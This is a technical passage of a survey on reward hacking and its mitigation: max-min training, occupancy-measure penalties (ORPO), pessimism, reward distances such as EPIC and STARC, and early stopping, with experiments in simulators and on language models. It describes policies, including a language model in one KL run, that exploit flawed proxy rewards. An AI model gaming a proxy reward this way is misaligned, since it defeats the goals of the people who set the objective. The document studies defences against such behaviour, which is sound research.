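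### Training against the worst correlated reward

The correlation does not determine the true reward, since many rewards have the same correlation with the proxy. Liu and colleagues train the policy that does best under the worst of them. Their max-min objective is

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{R}\ J(\pi,R),$$

where $R$ ranges over all rewards that have correlation $r$ with the proxy and a fixed mean and standard deviation under the reference policy. The mean and standard deviation do not change which policy is best.

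Liu and colleagues solve the inner minimization with Lagrange multipliers, but splitting the reward into two parts gives the same formula in a few lines. Write $Z = r\tilde Z + W$. Under $\nu$, the remainder $W$ has mean zero and variance $1-r^2$, and it is uncorrelated with $\tilde Z$. Averaging under $\mu_\pi$ gives

$$g = r\tilde g + \langle\mu_\pi,W\rangle = r\tilde g + \langle\nu,(w_\pi-1)W\rangle,$$

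where $w_\pi$ is the density ratio. Since $W$ is uncorrelated with $\tilde Z$, we can subtract any multiple of $\tilde Z$ from $w_\pi-1$ without changing the last average. The best multiple is $\tilde g$, which reduces the average square of $w_\pi-1$ from $\chi^2$ to $\chi^2-\tilde g^2$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality now gives

$$g \ge r\tilde g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\nu)-\tilde g^2}.$$

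An adversary can attain this bound by choosing $W$ proportional to $-(w_\pi-1-\tilde g\tilde Z)$, so no better bound can be derived from the correlation, the proxy gain and the divergence alone.

For the policy that always goes to X, the max-min bound equals the true loss, $-2.86$. This is because, with three states, only two standardized rewards have a correlation of 0.82 with the proxy, and the true reward is the worse of the two for this policy. Under the other reward, the policy would gain 7.46.

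Both bounds are positive exactly when $\tilde g > \sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. The max-min bound is more accurate, but it does not prove that any additional policy beats the reference. If no policy meets the condition, the reference policy maximizes both objectives, as it does in the example.

The ratio $\tilde g/\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is the correlation, on the reference data, between the proxy reward and the density ratio. The condition requires this correlation to exceed $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, which is 0.57 at $r=0.82$ and 0.14 at $r=0.99$. A policy meets the condition by shifting its time towards higher proxy rewards across the data. A policy that goes to X more often than the reference has a correlation of only 0.30, since most of its shift is into one rare state. Some policies that raise the true return also fail the condition. Laidlaw and colleagues construct environments where no policy has a positive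 bound, even though one raises both the true and the proxy return using only states and actions that the reference policy visits.

### Why a penalty on actions gives no such guarantee

RLHF usually penalizes the difference between the trained and reference policies' action probabilities, averaged over the states that the trained policy visits. This is easier to compute than a difference in occupancy, but small differences in actions can compound into large differences in which states the policies visit. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty of this kind can guarantee an improvement in true return. Their theorem covers every f-divergence (including KL and chi-squared) and every strictly increasing function of an f-divergence. For any such penalty and any correlation below 1, there is an environment where some policy improves the penalized objective but has a lower true return than the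 reference policy.

Their construction has two states where the proxy is correct and two, G and B, where it has the wrong sign. The true reward is 1 in G and $-1$ in B, while the proxy reward is $-1$ in G and 1 in B. The reference policy moves from G to B with probability $1-\gamma$ per step, and another policy does so twice as often. The table shows the result for a correlation of 0.5, where both reference returns are 0 and both standard deviations are 1.

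| | $\gamma=0.99$ | $\gamma=0.999$ |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of leaving G per step, reference policy | 1% | 0.1% |
| Chance of leaving G per step, other policy | 2% | 0.2% |
| Gain in proxy return, equal to the loss in true return | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Average KL divergence between actions | 0.00033 | 0.000032 |
| Occupancy penalty with the theorem's weight | 0.144 | 0.144 |

The KL penalty needs a weight of about 250 to cancel the proxy gain at $\gamma=0.99$ and about 2,600 at $\gamma=0.999$. Any weight fixed in advance is too small at a long enough horizon. The occupancy penalty exceeds the proxy gain at both discount factors.

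The theorem does not rule out a penalty that depends on the horizon and the size of the error. Two occupancy measures are at most $\bar e/(1-\gamma)$ apart, where $\bar e$ is the average action distance. If the designer knows the range of the reward error, a penalty equal to that range times $\bar e/(1-\gamma)$ therefore prevents any loss relative to the reference policy. At long horizons, such a strong penalty would usually let the policy change very little.

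### Estimating the penalty during training

Nobody can compute an occupancy measure directly in a large environment. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the density ratio with a discriminator, a neural network that learns to tell the trained policy's state-action pairs from the reference policy's. The network gives each pair a score $d(s,a)$, and training minimizes

$$\langle\mu_\pi,\ln(1+e^{-d})\rangle + \langle\nu,\ln(1+e^{d})\rangle.$$

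Setting the derivative at one pair to zero gives $\mu_\pi(s,a) = \nu(s,a)\,e^{d(s,a)}$, so the best score is the logarithm of the density ratio.

The estimated ratio then turns the penalty into a change in the reward. The derivative of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ with respect to $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ is $w_\pi(s,a)/\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can follow the gradient of the penalized objective by training on

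$$R'(s,a) = \tilde R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\chi^2}}\,e^{d(s,a)}.$$

The algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), repeats four steps. It runs both policies, trains the discriminator on the two sets of data, estimates $\chi^2$, and updates the policy on the modified reward. To keep training stable, it caps the penalty for each state-action pair and ignores the top and bottom 1% of values when it estimates $\chi^2$. Both adjustments weaken the penalty where the density ratio is largest, which is where the penalty matters most for the theorem's guarantee.

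Liu and colleagues found that ORPO also trained the discriminator too little, with only a few updates per round. The resulting policies still visited state-action pairs that the reference policy never visited. More discriminator training greatly reduced those visits and improved ORPO's worst-case return.

### Experiments with occupancy penalties

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in four environments other than language models, including the traffic simulator. In the pandemic simulator, the policy sets lockdown levels, and the proxy omits the political cost of some decisions. In the glucose simulator, the policy doses insulin for patients with type 1 diabetes, and the proxy emphasizes the cost of insulin over the patient's health. In a small gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes, and there is a sprinkler square from which every tomato appears watered. The table gives each method's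 median true return over five training runs at its best penalty weight, where higher is better.

| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
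| KL penalty on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Training without a penalty caused reward hacking in every environment. The glucose results fit the theory best. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy's actions, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. In this environment, the action penalties did not improve on the reference policy at any weight tested, while the chi-squared occupancy penalty closed about 86% of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward. The occupancy penalty closed only 11% of that gap in the pandemic simulator.

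In the gridworld, training with the penalty produced a better policy than training on the true reward, so the true-reward row is not a strict upper limit. The comparison also favours the penalty, because the penalty keeps the learned policy near a reference policy that was itself trained on the true reward and differs only in having a 10% chance of random actions.

Reporting the best weight for each method makes the results look easier to obtain than they are. Liu and colleagues point out that choosing the weight requires the true reward, which a designer does not have. In the glucose simulator, the chi-squared occupancy penalty beat the reference policy at three of the seven weights tested. The worst returns, from weights at the weak end of the range, were −93,300 to −164,000, still far above the −599,000 without a penalty.

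The best weights were also probably too small for the guarantee to apply. In the traffic, glucose and gridworld tests, the best weight was $0.2\,\sigma_{\tilde R}$, which is large enough for the theorem only if the correlation is at least 0.98. A weight of $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ is large enough for any correlation. At that weight, the policy did better than the reference policy in traffic and the gridworld and about as well in the pandemic simulator. In the glucose simulator it did worse, with a return of −113,300 compared with −72,600 for the reference. An exact maximizer of the objective could not do worse than the reference policy, so errors in the discriminator and in policy training are the likely causes of the glucose result.

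### Language models

When a language model produces a whole response in one step, the prompt does not depend on the policy, so a penalty on actions equals a penalty on occupancy. If each token is a separate action, the two KL penalties are still equal up to a factor of $1-\gamma$, because only one sequence of tokens leads to each text. Experiments on single responses can therefore compare chi-squared with KL penalties, but not occupancy with action penalties. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the difference between occupancy and action penalties to matter for agents that hold long conversations or use tools, since their actions affect what they see next.

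The experiment used a 70-million-parameter reward model as the proxy and an 8-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. The policy, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, was trained on the proxy. It scored 16.37 on the larger reward model before this training and 9.16 after training without a penalty. At the best weight for each penalty, the policy scored 16.94 with chi-squared and 16.81 with KL. The chi-squared penalty improved on the starting score at five of the nine weights tested, and the KL penalty did so at two.

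GPT-4o mini then compared the trained models' responses with the starting model's. The median win rate was 52.8% with the chi-squared penalty and 51.5% with KL, so both gains were small. The penalties differed more in reliability. Across five runs, the win rate ranged from 52.0% to 54.0% with chi-squared and from 11.9% to 53.8% with KL, because one KL run ended in reward hacking. Five runs is a small sample, and the models are tiny by current standards. The larger reward model is also an imperfect stand-in for the true reward, since Laidlaw and colleagues found that enough optimization could exploit it too.

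### Experiments with max-min training

Liu and colleagues tested max-min training in the same five environments, with five training runs each. Since the correlation $r$ is unknown in practice, they trained policies at several values of $r$ and kept the policy with the best worst-case return. The chosen values of $r$ ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. This selection does not use the true reward, but changing $r$ also changes the set of rewards over which the worst case is taken. They acknowledge that it is unclear which worst case is meaningful.

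The max-min policies had higher worst-case returns than ORPO while remaining competitive on the true and proxy rewards. The higher worst-case returns are not surprising, because max-min training optimizes this measure. The measure also leaves out runs that enter states the reference policy never visits, where the worst-case reward has no lower limit. Liu and colleagues report the time spent in such states separately.

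A better test used rewards that training had not targeted. They built these rewards for the traffic and pandemic simulators from the features in the true reward, some of which were missing from the proxy. At each of several correlations, they drew 1,000 sets of feature weights and averaged each policy's return over them. Max-min training gave the highest average and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations in both simulators.

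Another version lets the adversary choose only nonnegative weights on known features, such as speed or the distance between cars. This rules out implausible rewards, but it helps only if the true reward is among those that remain. The adversary's weights also show which features a policy is most vulnerable to. This version did best when the worst case used the proxy's own features, but its advantage shrank when the evaluation included features it had not trained on.

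### When the good policy is far from the reference

An occupancy penalty discourages every large departure from the reference policy, including good ones. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested whether any penalty weight would rank a good policy above both the reference policy and a reward-hacking policy. In each of four gridworlds, they trained the reference agent in a safe version of the environment, the hacking agent on the proxy reward, and the good agent on the true reward.

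Suppose the good policy gains $a$ in proxy return over the reference at divergence $p$, and the hacking policy gains a larger amount $b$ at a larger divergence $q$. The good policy beats the reference if $\lambda < a/p$ and beats the hacking policy if $\lambda > (b-a)/(q-p)$. Both can hold only if $a/p > b/q$, so the good policy must gain more proxy return per unit of divergence than the hacking policy. For example, if the good policy gains 1 at a divergence of 2 and the hacking policy gains 5 at a divergence of 6, $\lambda$ would have to be both below 0.5 and above 1.

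The table shows how many of the ten training runs had a suitable weight. It covers two ways of turning the agents' learned action values into random policies. The softmax policies choose higher-valued actions more often, and the $\epsilon$-greedy policies choose the highest-valued action except for a 5% chance of a random one.

| Gridworld | Softmax, $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ penalty | Softmax, KL penalty | $\epsilon$-greedy, $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ penalty | $\epsilon$-greedy, KL penalty |
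|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Absent Supervisor | 10 | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| Tomato Watering | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Rocks and Diamonds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In Rocks and Diamonds, no penalty weight worked in any run. Pressing a switch changes the proxy reward for a rock from −1 to 10, while a diamond is worth only 1, so hacking probably gains far more proxy return per unit of divergence than collecting diamonds does.

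The zeros show that the penalized objective would not rank the good policy above the reference. They do not show that penalized training would gain nothing, because this test only scored finished policies, and training might have found another policy that improved on the reference. The occupancy penalty worked well in the tomato gridworld of Laidlaw and colleagues, and the difference may come from the reference policies. Laidlaw and colleagues used a true-reward policy with random moves added, so a policy could improve on it just by making fewer random moves. Opryshko and colleagues used a policy that had learned in a different version of the environment.

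### Screening experience instead of penalizing distance

Opryshko and colleagues propose a method that does not need a reference policy. Their agent learns a reward model and an estimate of future value from initial data that contains no hacking. When the reward for a new experience differs from the model's prediction, the agent trains two copies of itself, one with the experience and one without, and scores the resulting policies using its current reward model and value estimate. It keeps the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other.

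If the scores are within $\epsilon$ of the true returns, accepting an experience produces a copy whose true return is at most $2\epsilon$ below the other copy's. The reasoning is the same as for the uniform bound, with one $\epsilon$ for each policy. This limit applies to each decision separately, so it does not by itself limit the loss over a long training run.

The method performed nearly as well as an agent trained on the true reward in all four gridworlds and in three simulated robot tasks, with ten runs each. The clean starting data may explain much of this result. When Opryshko and colleagues removed the screening and trained an agent on a reward model fitted only to those data, it still matched true-reward training in five of the seven tasks. In Box Moving, the method did no better than ordinary training on the proxy when it had no starting data. Screening made training 1.8 to 4.2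 times slower in the robot tasks.

The method detects rewards that conflict with what the agent has already learned, such as a sudden bonus from a faulty sensor, but not errors that the reward model has learned as normal. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of a boat-racing game in which an agent repeatedly collects boosts instead of following the track. If the reward model already values the boosts, the method would accept that behaviour. Using average speed as a proxy for commute time probably has the same problem.

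### Pessimism

Instead of penalizing distance from the reference policy, pessimistic training penalizes uncertainty about the reward. It subtracts from the proxy a margin $b(s,a)$ that is at least as large as the error, and by the regret identity the regret is then at most twice the average margin under the best policy. A similar limit holds against any other policy $\pi$. If $\hat\pi$ maximizes the lowered proxy, which never exceeds the true reward, then

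$$J(\hat\pi,R) \ge J(\hat\pi,\tilde R-b) \ge J(\pi,\tilde R-b) \ge J(\pi,R) - 2\langle\mu_\pi,b\rangle.$$

The last step holds because the true reward exceeds the lowered proxy by at most $2b$. If $\pi$ is the reference policy, $\hat\pi$ loses at most $2\langle\nu,b\rangle$ to it. Occupancy penalties guarantee no loss against the reference, but pessimism can guarantee performance close to that of a much better policy if the margins along that policy's path are small.

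Pessimism is also a form of max-min training. The inner minimization is trivial because, among all rewards within $b$ of the proxy, $\tilde R-b$ is the worst for every policy. This adversary can lower the reward by the full $b$ everywhere at once, while the adversary of Liu and colleagues has a fixed variance to distribute over the data. But their adversary can assign an arbitrarily low reward in a state that the reference policy never visits. If rewards are known to lie between 0 and 1, the pessimistic margin never has to exceed 1.

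Suppose that in the example the designer collects 100 samples from the reference policy and asks people to give each a noisy score between 0 and 1 whose average is the true reward. About 40% of the time, none of the samples is in X. Suppose this happens, with 90 samples in L and 10 in $s_0$, and the average scores equal the proxy rewards. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average, gives margins of 0.16 in L and 0.49 in $s_0$ that hold simultaneously with at least 95% confidence. In X the proxy reward is 1, and without data the margin must also be 1. Subtracting the margins lowers the proxy to 0.34 in L and 0 in X, so the policy goes to L. The regret bound is $2(0.1\times 0.49+0.9\times 0.16)\approx 0.39$. This is below the gap of 0.45 between the two deterministic policies, so the regret is zero.

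More data from X would change the decision if X were good. Suppose the true reward in X were 1 and the average of 50 scores from X were also 1. The margin would shrink to 0.22 and the lowered proxy would be 0.78, so the policy would go to X even though the reference policy almost never does. An occupancy penalty for visiting a rare state is the same whether or not anyone has checked the proxy there.

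A valid margin is hard to find. A designer can count samples when there are three states, but a neural reward model has to extrapolate to states and responses that nobody has scored. A common substitute is to train an ensemble of reward models and use their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. Models fitted to the same data can make the same mistake, so their disagreement does not bound the error. In Liu and colleagues' language-model test, an ensemble improved only slightly on the reference model's true return and had a lower worst-case return than max-min training.

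If the margin is too small in some places, let $e(s,a)$ be the amount by which the error exceeds it there, and zero elsewhere. The same chain of inequalities then gives

$$\text{Regret}(\hat\pi) \le 2\langle\mu_{\pi^*},b\rangle + \langle\mu_{\pi^*},e\rangle + \langle\mu_{\hat\pi},e\rangle.$$

The last term depends on the trained policy's occupancy measure, and training steers the policy towards places where the lowered proxy is still too high. In the example, a margin of 0.6 in X would lower the proxy there to 0.4. The policy would still go to L if the margin in L were below 0.1, but with L's margin of 0.16 it would go to X and lose the full 0.45.

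## Estimating the bound for a trained policy and judging whether it is informative

To apply these bounds to a real policy, a designer has to estimate the reward error, the density ratios and the transition errors from samples. An error in any of these estimates can make a bad policy look safe.

Regret depends on the best policy, which nobody knows, so the loss against the reference policy is the easier quantity to estimate. If the reference policy sometimes visits everything that the trained policy visits, that loss is

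$$J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)-J(\hat\pi,R) = \langle\nu,(1-w_{\hat\pi})D\rangle - \big[J(\hat\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},\tilde R)\big].$$

Estimating the average over $\nu$ requires true-reward labels on the reference policy's data and the density ratio $w_{\hat\pi}$. Labelling the trained policy's own behaviour is better when possible. The steps below are for cases where the policy is too risky to run outside a simulator or where people collected the labels before training.

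### Labelling the reference data

The designer draws $n$ pairs from $\nu$ by stopping fresh runs of the reference policy at random time steps, with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ for step $t$. Someone then scores each pair for true reward, and $D$ is that score minus the proxy reward.

The labels can be wrong too. If the labelling mistake is $B$, the measured error is $D+B$. Random mistakes unrelated to the proxy add $\langle\nu,B^2\rangle$ to the average squared error, so a bound based on that average becomes looser but stays valid. But if the labels share the proxy's mistake, $B=-D$ and the measured error is zero. This can happen when the same people or the same language model supplied both the labels and the judgements behind the proxy. More labels from the same source will not reveal the problem, because the estimate is already small and stable. The designer has to get part of the sample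 labelled by a different process, such as experts with more time or a measured outcome, and see whether the error rises. In the traffic example, that would mean timing commutes instead of asking observers whether the traffic looks good.

### The size of the error and its tail

When we measure the error of a reward model fitted to comparisons, we should first subtract its average error on each prompt. As Liu and colleagues explain in their survey of RLHF, comparisons between two responses to the same prompt determine only the difference in their rewards, so the model may be off by a different constant for each prompt. These constants don't affect how policies compare, because a policy does not choose the prompts.

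A sample with no errors doesn't rule out rare ones. If a share $p$ of the reference data has errors, the chance of missing all of them in $n$ samples is $(1-p)^n$, which falls below 5% once $p$ exceeds about $3/n$. If errors are at most 1, the average squared error could therefore be as high as $3/n$. For a policy with a chi-squared divergence of 89.1, like the one that always goes to X, the Cauchy–Schwarz bound on the average error is $\sqrt{90.1\times 3/n}$. Bringing this below 0.45 takes about 1,300 labeled samples with no errors.

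Unbounded errors are harder to measure because a few samples can dominate the average. Suppose the error is at least 1 and exceeds $x$ with probability $x^{-3}$. Its average square is 3, and a tenth of that comes from errors above 10, which occur about once in a thousand samples. A sample of 100 contains no such error about 90% of the time, and the estimate is then too low on average. A running average that jumps whenever a new largest error appears is a warning sign.

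### Weighting the samples

Given the density ratios, we can estimate the trained policy's average error directly, as the average of $w_{\hat\pi}D$ over the labelled samples. The estimate is poor if a few samples have most of the weight. The effective sample size measures this:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} \approx \frac{n}{1+\chi^2(\mu_{\hat\pi}\|\nu)}.$$

The approximation holds because the ratios average 1 under $\nu$ and their squares average $1+\chi^2$. For the policy that always goes to X, 10,000 samples have an effective sample size of about $10{,}000/90.1\approx 111$. About 90 samples are in X. Each has a weight of 100, and together they make up 90% of the total weight. The 8,910 samples in L have a weight of zero.

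The effective sample size is a rule of thumb that is most accurate when the errors are unrelated to the ratios. In the example, all the error is in X, where the ratio is largest. The weighted average has a standard error of 0.094, while 111 samples drawn from the trained policy would give 0.028.

The effective sample size can also be high when coverage is worst. Suppose the reference policy never goes to X. Its samples are then all in $s_0$, with a weight of 1, or in L, with a weight of 0. The effective size of 10,000 samples is 1,000, nine times the earlier figure, but no sample contains any information about X. The problem is visible in the average weight, which should be 1 but is 0.1, because the trained policy spends the other 0.9 of its time in X. In large environments the ratios come from a discriminator, whose errors can also move the average away from 1. It therefore helps to check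 the discriminator's scores on the trained policy's simulated runs, because the scores are very high in regions without reference data.

We can build the missing weight into the bound. Cap the ratios at a constant $c$ and assume the largest possible error, $b$, for all the time that the capped weights leave out:

$$\langle\mu_{\hat\pi},|D|\rangle \le \langle\nu,\min(w_{\hat\pi},c)\,|D|\rangle + b\,\big(1-\langle\nu,\min(w_{\hat\pi},c)\rangle\big).$$

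With $c=10$ and the original reference policy, the capped weights cover 0.19 of the trained policy's time and contribute 0.09 to the error. The remaining 0.81 is added in full, so the bound is 0.9, which equals the actual error. Capping without this correction would give 0.09, a tenth of the actual error. The formula also works when the reference policy never visits X, again giving a bound of 0.9.

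### The environment and the horizon

These estimates hold for the training environment. If only the start-state distribution changes in deployment, the designer multiplies the limit on each policy's average absolute error by $\kappa$, the largest ratio of start-state probabilities. If the transitions change, the designer adds twice the simulation error, $2\eta$, to the loss against the reference policy. With a transition error of $\varepsilon_T=0.01$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the tight simulation lemma gives $2\eta\approx 0.09$ at $\gamma=0.9$ and 0.66 at $\gamma=0.99$.

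Training data can't show new situations that arise in deployment, such as the moved coin in CoinRun. If deployment logs exist, even unlabeled ones, a discriminator can be trained to tell their states from the training states. If it separates the two sets perfectly, the reward error measured in training is weak evidence about the error in deployment.

Everything so far is in normalized units, so the last step before comparing the bound with total returns is to multiply it by $1/(1-\gamma)$. Omitting this factor makes the bound 100 times too small at $\gamma=0.99$.

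### Comparing with the trivial bound

Whatever the proxy, regret cannot exceed the difference between the true returns of the best and worst policies. Similarly, if rewards cannot be negative, a policy's loss against the reference policy cannot exceed the reference policy's own true return, which can already be estimated from the labelled samples. A bound on regret or on this loss is informative only if it is below the corresponding limit.

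The table shows the results of applying the procedure to two policies in the example, using 10,000 labelled samples and exact density ratios. The calculation assumes that each estimated loss equals the actual loss and adds two standard errors. All values are normalized.

| | Goes to X 3% of the time | Always goes to X |
|---|---|---|
| Effective sample size | 9,650 | 111 |
| Actual loss against the reference policy | 0.009 | 0.4455 |
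| Standard error of the estimated loss | 0.002 | 0.094 |
| Estimated loss plus two standard errors | 0.013 | 0.63 |
| Largest possible loss | 0.4455 | 0.4455 |

For the policy that goes to X 3% of the time, the upper limit is 3% of the largest possible loss, so the policy is nearly as good as the reference. For the policy that always goes to X, the limit is above the largest possible loss and is therefore uninformative. The largest possible loss in total return at $\gamma=0.9$ is 4.455. A designer who compared this policy's limit of 0.63 with that number would wrongly conclude that the policy loses at most 14% of it, because the limit is not measured in total return.

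A policy with poor coverage may still be excellent, so an uninformative bound does not show that the policy is bad. The designer needs labels from the policy's own behaviour to find out.

### Reward distances that ignore harmless differences

The average error also counts shaping terms and changes of scale, which cause no regret. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, define a distance between rewards that ignores both. They call it EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It lets the reward depend on the next state $s'$ and starts by replacing each reward with a canonical version:

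$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are random states and $A$ is a random action, all drawn independently from fixed distributions. Shaping with a potential $\Phi$ lowers the reward for leaving $s$ by $\Phi(s)$. It also lowers the average that the formula subtracts for $s$ by the same amount, so the two changes cancel. The potential of $s'$ cancels against the average for $s'$ in the same way, and the last term removes the remaining constants.

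The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two canonical rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions, called the coverage distribution. Correlation does not depend on scale, so the distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and a positive factor. It is 1 for canonical rewards that are exact opposites.

EPIC detects the problem in the example, even though the average error is only 0.009. When rewards depend only on the current state, the canonical reward is $\gamma$ times the reward of the next state, minus a constant. On the reference policy's transitions, the next state is always L or X. The true reward is higher in L and the proxy reward is higher in X, so the correlation between the canonical rewards is $-1$ and the distance is 1. The distance is 1 however rarely the reference policy goes to X, as long as it sometimes does. If the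 coverage distribution instead gives all three states equal weight as next states, the correlation is 0 and the distance falls to 0.71, because a third of the weight is on $s_0$, which no transition reaches.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a policy optimal for the proxy loses, in total return, at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\|R\|_2}{1-\gamma}\;D_{\text{EPIC}}(R,\tilde R),$$

where $\|R\|_2$ is the $L_2$ norm of the true reward. The constant $K$ measures coverage. Multiplying the coverage distribution by $K$ must give at least the probability of each transition, at every time step, under the true-optimal and the proxy-optimal policy. In the example $K$ is 1,000, since the proxy-optimal policy is certain to move from $s_0$ to X at the start and this transition makes up 0.1% of the reference data.

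The constants make the bound hard to use numerically. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible loss is $1/(1-\gamma)$. Even with $K=1$ and $\|R\|_2=1$, the bound is below this only if the distance is under 1/16, which requires a correlation above 0.992. With $K=100$, the correlation must exceed 0.999999.

Because the canonical reward does not depend on the transition probabilities, the bound holds in any environment where $K$ is finite. Gleave and colleagues describe two gridworld rewards that have the same optimal policy if the agent moves exactly as intended. If the agent sometimes slips, one reward makes it better to stay away from a cliff edge. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, but testing trained policies without slipping would suggest that they are equivalent.

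Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, object that EPIC's bound is relative to the size of the reward, which can be huge even when all policies have nearly the same return. They want a bound relative to the range of returns. Their family of distances has three steps:

1. Replace each reward with a canonical version that is the same for all rewards that differ only by shaping or by how they divide a fixed expected reward among the possible next states.
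2. Divide each canonical reward by its norm, which removes the scale.
3. Measure the distance between the results.

One canonical version of the reward is the advantage $A^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')]$ for any fixed policy $\pi$. In the example, if $\pi$ chooses L or X with equal probability, the true reward gives advantages in $s_0$ of 2.25 for L and $-2.25$ for X. The proxy gives $-2.25$ and 2.25, so the standardized rewards are as far apart as possible.

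For any STARC distance $d$ there is a constant $U$ such that, if the proxy ranks $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$, then

$$J(\pi_1,R)-J(\pi_2,R) \le U\,\big(\max_\pi J(\pi,R)-\min_\pi J(\pi,R)\big)\,d(R,\tilde R).$$

This bound covers policies that stop short of the proxy maximum, whereas Gleave and colleagues' bound is for optimal policies. Some pair of policies also attains a lower bound of the same form with a smaller constant, so a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. No distance that ignores the transitions, including EPIC, can have such a lower bound. For example, if the next state does not depend on the action, differences in state rewards cannot cause regret, however large they are.

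Skalse and colleagues prove that $U$ exists but do not give its value. Following the steps of their proof gives $U = 2/(1-\gamma)$ if we divide by the range of total returns and use the largest difference as the distance. The bound then improves on the trivial one only if the distance is below $(1-\gamma)/2$, which is 0.005 at $\gamma=0.99$.

Estimating a distance from samples can cause larger problems than the constant. In Reacher, a simulated control task, Skalse and colleagues estimated the distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, which is actually 0. Their estimate was 0.90, compared with 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negated reward. They attribute this to the estimator, which sums absolute values, so noise always raises the estimate. The ranking was still right, so such estimates can help choose between proxies, but they cannot be used in a regret bound.

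Coverage can also mislead the designer even when the estimate is accurate. For a maze task, Gleave and colleagues built a proxy called Mirage that equals the true reward except near one remote state, where it is higher than at the goal. The table compares Mirage's distance from the true reward under different coverage distributions with that of a proxy learned by regression on true-reward labels.

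| | Mirage | Learned by regression |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC distance, random policy's data | 0.017 | 0.036 |
| EPIC distance, expert's data | 0.00005 | 0.034 |
| EPIC distance, mixture of both | 0.397 | 0.026 |
| True return after training on the proxy | −30.4 | −5.5 |

Mirage looks like the better proxy on data from either policy alone. Only the mixture visits the remote state often enough to reveal Mirage's error, because it both gets past the wall and strays from the goal.

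Both distances also require the true reward, which is rarely available outside benchmarks. When it is unavailable, Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping reward models that come from different methods or data, because a large group is more likely to be correct. As with ensembles, this fails if the models share a mistake.

### Worst cases and typical cases

A bound gives the loss from the worst reward error that fits the measurements, and most errors cause less loss. Skalse and colleagues compared reward distances with actual regret for 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states. The correlation was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for the advantage version of STARC, or 0.87 with a different norm. These distances therefore predict typical regret much better than their worst-case constants suggest, at least in random environments.

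Karwowski and colleagues explain geometrically why the true return often rises at first and falls later. Suppose training moves the occupancy measure in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest. Inside the polytope, this is the proxy's direction, so the true return rises as long as the angle between the projected rewards is below 90 degrees. When the path reaches a face of the polytope, it has to turn and continue along the face. Each turn moves the path further from the proxy's direction, so training is more likely to lower the true return in its later stages.

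Their early-stopping rule uses this geometry. Suppose the designer knows that the true and proxy rewards are at most an angle $\theta$ apart. If $\pi_i$ and $\pi_{i+1}$ are successive policies in training, the rule stops at $\pi_i$ when

$$\frac{J(\pi_{i+1},\tilde R)-J(\pi_i,\tilde R)}{\|\mu_{\pi_{i+1}}-\mu_{\pi_i}\|} < \sin\theta\;\|M\tilde R\|,$$

where $M\tilde R$ is the proxy after projection. The left side is the proxy gain per unit of distance moved. It falls below the threshold when the path is more than $90^\circ-\theta$ away from the proxy's direction, because some reward within $\theta$ of the proxy would then go down. With $\theta=30^\circ$, training stops once the path has turned by more than 60 degrees.

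The rule prevented a fall in true return in every experiment, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. In roughly four fifths of runs, the true return would not have fallen without the rule, so stopping early could only lower the final true return. The rule is worth using only if a fall would be much worse than a missed gain.

The rule also depends entirely on $\theta$. In the example with two destinations, the polytope is a line segment, so the path never turns and the rule never stops training if $\theta$ is set below 90 degrees. The actual angle is 180 degrees, so the rule would not protect a designer who estimated $\theta$ from the correlation of 0.82 on the reference data.

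The damage from an error in the proxy also depends on the training algorithm. Policy gradient, the standard way to train language models on rewards, changes an output's score at a rate proportional to the output's current probability times its advantage, so errors on improbable outputs have little effect at first. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove that if the proxy is wrong only on outputs with a low enough initial probability, training on the proxy gives nearly the same policy as training on the true reward, up to a chosen training time.

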